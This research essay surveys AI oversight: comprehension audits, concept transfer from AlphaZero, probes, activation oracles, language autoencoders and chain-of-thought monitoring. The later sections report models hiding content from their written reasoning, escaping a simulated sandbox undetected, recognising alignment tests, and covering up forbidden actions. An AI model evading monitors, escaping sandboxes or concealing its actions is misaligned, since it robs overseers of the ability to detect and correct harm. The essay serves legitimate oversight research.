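*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code submissions and reviews in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the period up to June 2026. A typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

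The rate of comments per line may have fallen because there was more code to review, even if reviewers were as interested as before. The amount of code rose by 183%, to almost three times as much, so the same number of comments would have reduced the rate to about 35% of its earlier level, close to what happened. Either way, each line received less human attention, unless reviewers read as carefully as before and found less to say.

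The share of changes that received any human review is less alarming. It stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The lowest rates, below 30%, were for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, and even in 2024 the rate for these accounts was only about 50%.

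Reviewers may also be losing the knowledge they need. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports figures from what appears to be the same work. People who delegated the coding to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it. The participants were learning something new, so the results are weaker evidence about experienced reviewers.

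*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight demand as how much oversight a research process needs, and oversight capacity as how much its overseers could provide given their expertise, time and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight carried out. An organisation with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if it is careless or in a hurry.

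Suppose a team needs to review 600 changes a week but reviews only 500. If AI agents raise the number needing review to 3,000, the gap grows from 100 to 2,500. Better tools might let the same people review 2,000, four times as many as before, but the gap would still be 1,000, ten times its original size. Automation can also narrow the gap, for example if AI systems make fewer errors than people or if their detailed logs make errors easier to trace. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that would help answer this, including how researchers divide their time and how many defects reviewers miss, but don't report results for them.

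Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to measure understanding directly. In their proposed comprehension audits, an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Contributors get little notice and cannot use AI to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does, how it fails and why they built it that way. If no one can, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until someone can.

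Auditors would need to examine only a random sample of projects. If contributors fail to understand a quarter of the projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme, and its standards for passing are untested. It could also become a formality if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

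Sampling and extra reviewers help when there is too much work to check, because someone with enough time could understand each piece. More time does not close a concept gap. If the chemical plant's agent changed 10,000 familiar settings a day, the engineers could check a random hundred and learn a good deal about the rest. But they could spend all day studying a single change the agent made because of *q* and still approve it without understanding *q*.

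The audits do not try to close the second kind of gap. Bodkin and colleagues do not require contributors to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands, since otherwise nobody would pass. An engineer could pass by explaining how a model was trained and tested, without knowing what any of its internal variables represent.

### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes rely on work that none of them understands, as in mathematics. Suppose an AI writes a proof in Lean that no method can multiply two large matrices in fewer than a certain number of operations. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before.

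Someone who wants to use the theorem has to understand its statement and check that the Lean version means the same thing, but they don't have to follow the proof. The proof may use concepts that the AI invented and no mathematician has named, but the statement uses only definitions that people wrote. If the checker accepts the proof, a reader can rely on the result without translating those concepts.

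A proof checker also avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it checks every step and nobody has to guess where a flaw might be. This works only if somebody has written out the entire argument in a form that a machine can check, which Barnes and Christiano's debaters couldn't do for a question about a ball on a string.

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but someone still has to understand the proof to explain why the theorem matters and what to try next. A comprehension audit could test whether anyone understands it.

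Most of what an overseer needs to know cannot be proved this way. At the chemical plant, engineers could ask for a proof that the control program keeps the temperature within certain limits, but not for a proof that the new settings are harmless, because no agreed definitions and axioms connect temperatures to lung damage. Only the agent's model connects them, through *q*. The engineers cannot judge the argument for harmlessness without understanding the AI's concept, because the conclusion depends on what it means.

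The experiments on debate and feedback have the same advantage as the theorem, since the researchers state every question in terms the judge can follow. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from people who had no time limit, and from tests that such people had written. Their evaluators therefore made mistakes because they lacked time and attention, and more careful people could have avoided them. Recchia's participants may not have known the law of evidence, which lawyers do know. Carro's participants only had to decide which of two English sentences was true.

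These studies are good evidence about observation and inference gaps, and about how easily a confident adviser can mislead people. They provide little evidence about concept gaps, in which the judge would not know what to ask. Researchers could study a concept gap by giving the debaters an idea that the judges lack, and letting the judges ask their own questions instead of choosing between two given answers. The engineers would be in the same position as those judges with *q*. They could hold a fair debate about whether the filter was running too fast and never ask what was in the air.

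## Studies of putting an AI's concepts into human terms

The best evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine comes from chess, where programs have long played better than any person and the result of a game shows who was right.

### Teaching grandmasters to play like AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be accurately predicted from its network's activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

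When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and picks the one it rates highest. At each position along the way, a layer of its network produces a list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, so that the weighted sum *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. To find *v*, they compared the chosen continuation with worse ones from the same search, and required that

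*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They then looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most of its entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information.

This method produces many candidates, including ideas that every player knows and quirks of a single position. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

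The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns in the network's activity, first using AlphaZero's games and then using games between people. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, and 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

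The four grandmasters in the final test were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the longer first version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each tried about four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

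| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The detour matters in one line of play, where White gives up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, and stands better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If that pawn were still on h7, White would have a losing position. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

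The study was small and had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues accept that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. They did include a comparison when they tested the earlier version of AlphaZero, and positions illustrating a concept helped it much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games.

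It is hard to say whether the grandmasters gained a new concept or learned to use old ones more freely. Players already knew the parts of the bishop manoeuvre but found the combination surprising. Schut and colleagues offer only rough descriptions, such as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and point out that any description will resemble existing ideas because its words come from them. A new concept might therefore need a new term.

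For oversight, the choice of answer key matters more than the number of players. A grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's move has learned what AlphaZero would do. This is useful in chess, because the program is better at winning and only winning counts. But the engineers at the chemical plant could study a hundred of their agent's past settings in the same way and learn to predict the four-degree change without knowing that it damages lungs. To help an overseer, the puzzles would have to test knowledge of what an action leads to.

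An overseer also can't choose to learn only the easy concepts, because the ones that matter for judging a plan may be hard. Many of the discarded chess concepts were probably familiar or useless, but nobody tested people on the concepts that failed the first filter.

### Inventing words

The grandmasters didn't need names for what they learned, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people usually will. Been Kim also worked on the chess study. The three researchers start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose inventing words, some for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn.

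A good neologism must be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. At the plant, a name for tonight's exact mixture of gases would be useless tomorrow, while "air quality" would not distinguish *q* from everything else in the air.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea with two new words. One let them control the length of a language model's answers, and the other let them get more varied answers from it. People could already describe length and variety, so these experiments show that a model can learn a new word for a human concept, but not that people can learn a word for a model's concept, which informed oversight requires.

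A name would still help the engineers. If they called *q* "haze", they could ask the agent for settings that keep haze low, compare notes about it and look for it in old records. But they wouldn't know from the name whether haze is good or bad, so they would have to find its link to lung disease.

### Probing for a concept people already have

Engineers who know which consequence worries them can skip the naming and search the agent's model for that consequence. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier fitted to a network's internal activity. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Fitting the weights requires labelled examples.

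People can label only the cases they understand, which raises the question of whether a probe fitted to easy cases will give true answers on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues asked the same question about their reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was an early test. The researchers trained language models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared.

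In the most important experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Suppose the task is addition and Bob's answers are always ten too high. The model would answer yes when asked in Bob's context whether 4,618 + 2,775 is 7,403, although the correct sum is 7,393. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would output "true", while one that had found the model's own record of the sum would output "false".

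The probes' outputs matched the truth to a significant extent. Training them only on easy examples made them slightly less accurate on hard questions. Probes trained on Bob's mistaken labels also carried over to other contexts without simply following the model's output. The researchers took this as evidence that the models represented the right answers in the same way regardless of who was asking.

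This was encouraging for anyone hoping to train a direct translator, since the probes generalised from cases people could label to cases where the model's output was wrong. However, the experiment did not test the problem in the SmartVault, where a probe could track the beliefs of a careful observer who has been fooled. Those beliefs match the truth on every case the observer can label. In the experiment, the probe could instead have tracked Bob's answers, which differ from the truth by a rule the researchers chose. The models had also learned arithmetic and general facts from human writing, so their knowledge was probably already in a form close to human concepts.

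A probe can also mislead by detecting information that the network contains but doesn't use. In their 2023 version, Schut and colleagues checked for this by pushing AlphaZero's internal activity slightly in the direction of a known chess concept. AlphaZero then did better on puzzles that call for that concept, and the effect was largest for the concept vectors that had scored best on positions not used to fit them. They also cite work in which different sets of labelled examples led to inconsistent conclusions about the same model. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity will also miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

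Probes never give the overseer a new concept, because somebody has to supply the labels, but they can sometimes make a new concept unnecessary. The engineers could label each of the agent's old settings according to whether lung disease rose in the following years, and fit a probe to the activity those settings had caused in the agent's model. If *q* predicts lung disease as well as the agent's records suggest, the probe should give it a large weight. Tonight the probe would then predict that people will fall ill, even though none of the engineers had heard of *q*. This works only if one of the engineers has thought to check for lung disease.

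### Tools that describe a model's activity in words

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask needs something closer to a description. Since at least 2024, researchers have trained language models to read other language models' activations and describe them in English.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer any question about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training, which combines question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles handled tasks quite different from those they were trained on, and that more varied training data consistently improved them.

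One test used the game Taboo. Researchers trained a language model to help a user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. An oracle that read the model's activations revealed both the word and the purpose of the game. The researchers could check this answer because they had chosen the word.

Activations carry a good deal of information about the text that produced them, so in many other tests an oracle might reconstruct that text and then answer as any reader of it would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this a text-inversion confound and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. If a model has read a story about a man hiding a key, and the oracle reports that the model is representing a hidden key, nobody can tell whether the oracle found this in the model's reasoning or inferred it from the reconstructed story. In the second case, the oracle resembles the human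 simulator, since it infers its answer from evidence that the overseer could have read directly.

The same work suggests partial remedies. It gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions, trains it on text the model itself wrote, improves the conversations, and feeds in the activations at greater strength. The researchers expect the largest gains to come from a better training task, which they have not found.

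### Rewarding a description for being reversible

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic developed to turn the internal activity of its Claude models into readable text, use a different training task. An ordinary autoencoder compresses data into a short code and then tries to rebuild the data from the code. Here the code is a passage of English. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation *h* in words. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*, of the original activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective as

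maximise cos(*ĥ*, *h*), where *ĥ* = reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*)).

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Even mismatched activations tend to resemble each other, so the score needs a baseline. If the reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.6 with the wrong activations and 0.9 with the right ones, the adjusted score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

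No person judges the descriptions during this stage, which makes the method attractive for informed oversight. Christiano and colleagues worried that a reporter would learn to say what its human trainers believe. An autoencoder is rewarded for preserving information, whether or not anyone would have believed it.

But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even to use words in their normal sense. If the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" whenever *q* was high, and the reconstructor learned to interpret it that way, they would score just as well as a pair that used "lung damage". They use ordinary English mainly because of their initial training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable when both began as exact copies of the model under study, so developers first train them on activations paired with Claude's summaries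 of the preceding text. The verbaliser therefore begins by describing what a reader of the text would notice, and has to learn to describe anything else in the activations through reconstruction training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how reliably a good reconstruction indicates that an account is true, using activations from 40 conversations. It used a stand-in for the reconstructor as a judge to compare the original account of an activation with rival accounts. The original won all 320 comparisons in which the rival described a different activation. In a separate test, the judge matched accounts to the correct one of the 40 activations 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

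The next test compared the original account with fluent versions of it in which one, two or four claims had been made false. The original had the better reconstruction score in only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score could therefore be used to match an account to its activation, but it barely distinguished true accounts from falsified ones.

This is because the correct parts of a description help to identify the activation even if another part is wrong. "An angry letter in French about an unpaid debt" and "a polite letter in French about an unpaid debt" lead to similar reconstructions, and either would pick out the right activation from a varied set of 40. But an overseer may care only about whether the letter is angry or polite. If the same rate held at the chemical plant, engineers who used the score to choose between "these settings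 are harmless" and "these settings are harmful" would be right about six times in ten.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, address a related flaw in ordinary reconstruction, which rewards a description for leading to one good guess at the activation. If an activation were a single number, one description might imply that it is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another that it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so reconstruction cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Lek and colleagues instead reward the verbaliser according to how probable its description makes the actual activation. In tests on three families of language models, this kept the usefulness of ordinary training while slowing the growth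 of invented claims and badly written descriptions.

Another shortcut is to copy the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a verbaliser the activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text, rather than one. This improved its results on a test about historical periods and made no clear difference on the others, but its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the text, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens, with no description, accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 80% for the full system, so a verbaliser could get much of its score by copying the text without explaining anything. Based on their other tests, the researchers did not think this was a serious problem yet.

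The overall score is a poor guide to whether any particular claim is right, so it makes sense to check the claims one at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* audited 1,517 claims from a publicly released autoencoder, checking whether each was true of the activation and grounded in it. A claim can be true without being grounded, because a verbaliser can add a plausible remark from general knowledge that happens to be right. The paper also proposes changing the model whose activations people want to read, so that they become easier to decode. It measures how much worse this makes the model at predicting text, and calls the extra error a "tax", which will make the method uncompetitive if it is large.

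Developers are using these tools anyway. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also describes a need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, since these investigations often depend on knowing what the model represented when it acted.

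Investigation is a sensible use for an unreliable translator, because an investigator can treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence. An overseer who has to approve a plan before it takes effect has less to check the description against.

### Reading what the model writes for itself

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, puts at least some of what the model does into words that overseers can read without special tools. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety that could disappear if developers trained models carelessly.

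A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one way to test this, called an intervention evaluation. Researchers change something in the model's environment and see whether a monitor can tell from the written reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. For example, they might add a hint that points to answer B. If the model switches from A to B, the monitor should be able to find evidence of the hint in the reasoning.

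*Monitoring Monitorability* used this and other tests on leading models and found them generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the models' reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The paper also argues that the reasoning text only needs to let overseers identify the things they care about, such as whether an action will cause harm, and doesn't have to be a faithful record of the whole computation. For example, the text could omit nearly everything that happened inside the model and still mention a plan to cheat.

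This standard resembles the narrower demand that Christiano settled on, but it still assumes that the agent writes down the relevant fact in words the monitor recognises. Written reasoning can close an inference gap by setting out a long argument that nobody had time to construct. But the agent's reasoning about tonight's settings would reveal *q* only if the agent put *q* into words, and a model that can compute *q* internally doesn't need to.

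Models are getting better at leaving things out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

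The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion the following month. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

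The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

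In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

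The sandbox result is about monitoring actions, and it strengthens the case for reading the reasoning too, but the mathematics result suggests that there will be less reasoning to read. A student's 40 minutes of work on a hard problem might fill several pages, and a monitor that relied on those pages would now see only the answer. Lindsey cites this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly, and notes that Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As overseers rely more on such monitors, it becomes more important to be able to tell when the monitors' translations are wrong.

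### Marking a translation when nobody has the answer

Researchers could score these tools because they already knew the answers, having chosen the secret word in Taboo, trained the models to make Bob's mistakes and inserted the hints. An overseer needs the tool most when nobody knows the answer, and a high score on known facts doesn't show whether the tool is a direct translator or a human simulator.

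Another weakness of planted answers is that the model may recognise the test. AISI found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Even if a tool accurately describes a model's activity during such a test, that activity may not occur elsewhere.

Sometimes people can get the answer later. The plant's engineers could give a tool the agent's activations from ten years ago, ask it which settings would harm people, and compare its replies with the hospital records since then. If the tool had never seen those records, this would be a fair test of a concept gap, because people can count patients without understanding *q*. But the test is slow, and it covers only the kinds of harm that have already been recorded.

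Researchers can also create a concept gap deliberately by using a weaker AI as the overseer. The chess study came close to this. Its researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student and trained it on concepts it lacked. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student played as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. The researchers could measure the gap as it closed by comparing the student's moves with the finished program's. But the student learned by adjusting its parameters to match AlphaZero's choice of moves. A similar experiment for oversight would have to give the student an explanation instead, and ask it to predict consequences that only the stronger system could foresee.

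A third kind of test looks at what a concept does inside the model, so it needs no answer key. Schut and colleagues strengthened a chess concept in AlphaZero's network and its play improved on the matching puzzles, which was evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept. The engineers could raise *q* in their agent's model, leave everything else alone and see which of its forecasts change. If the forecast for lung disease rises, they have learned what *q* means for the people downwind, however the agent describes it. This suits informed oversight well because the aim is to find out what the agent knows, and its forecasts reflect that.

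The engineers still have to look at the right forecast. They have many chances to notice a concept that leaves traces in many separate observations, as a natural latent does, but fewer chances to notice a slow illness. If they watch only the forecast for local hospital admissions, and the agent's model implies that sick people will go to another town, that forecast stays flat when they raise *q*, and they record *q* as harmless.
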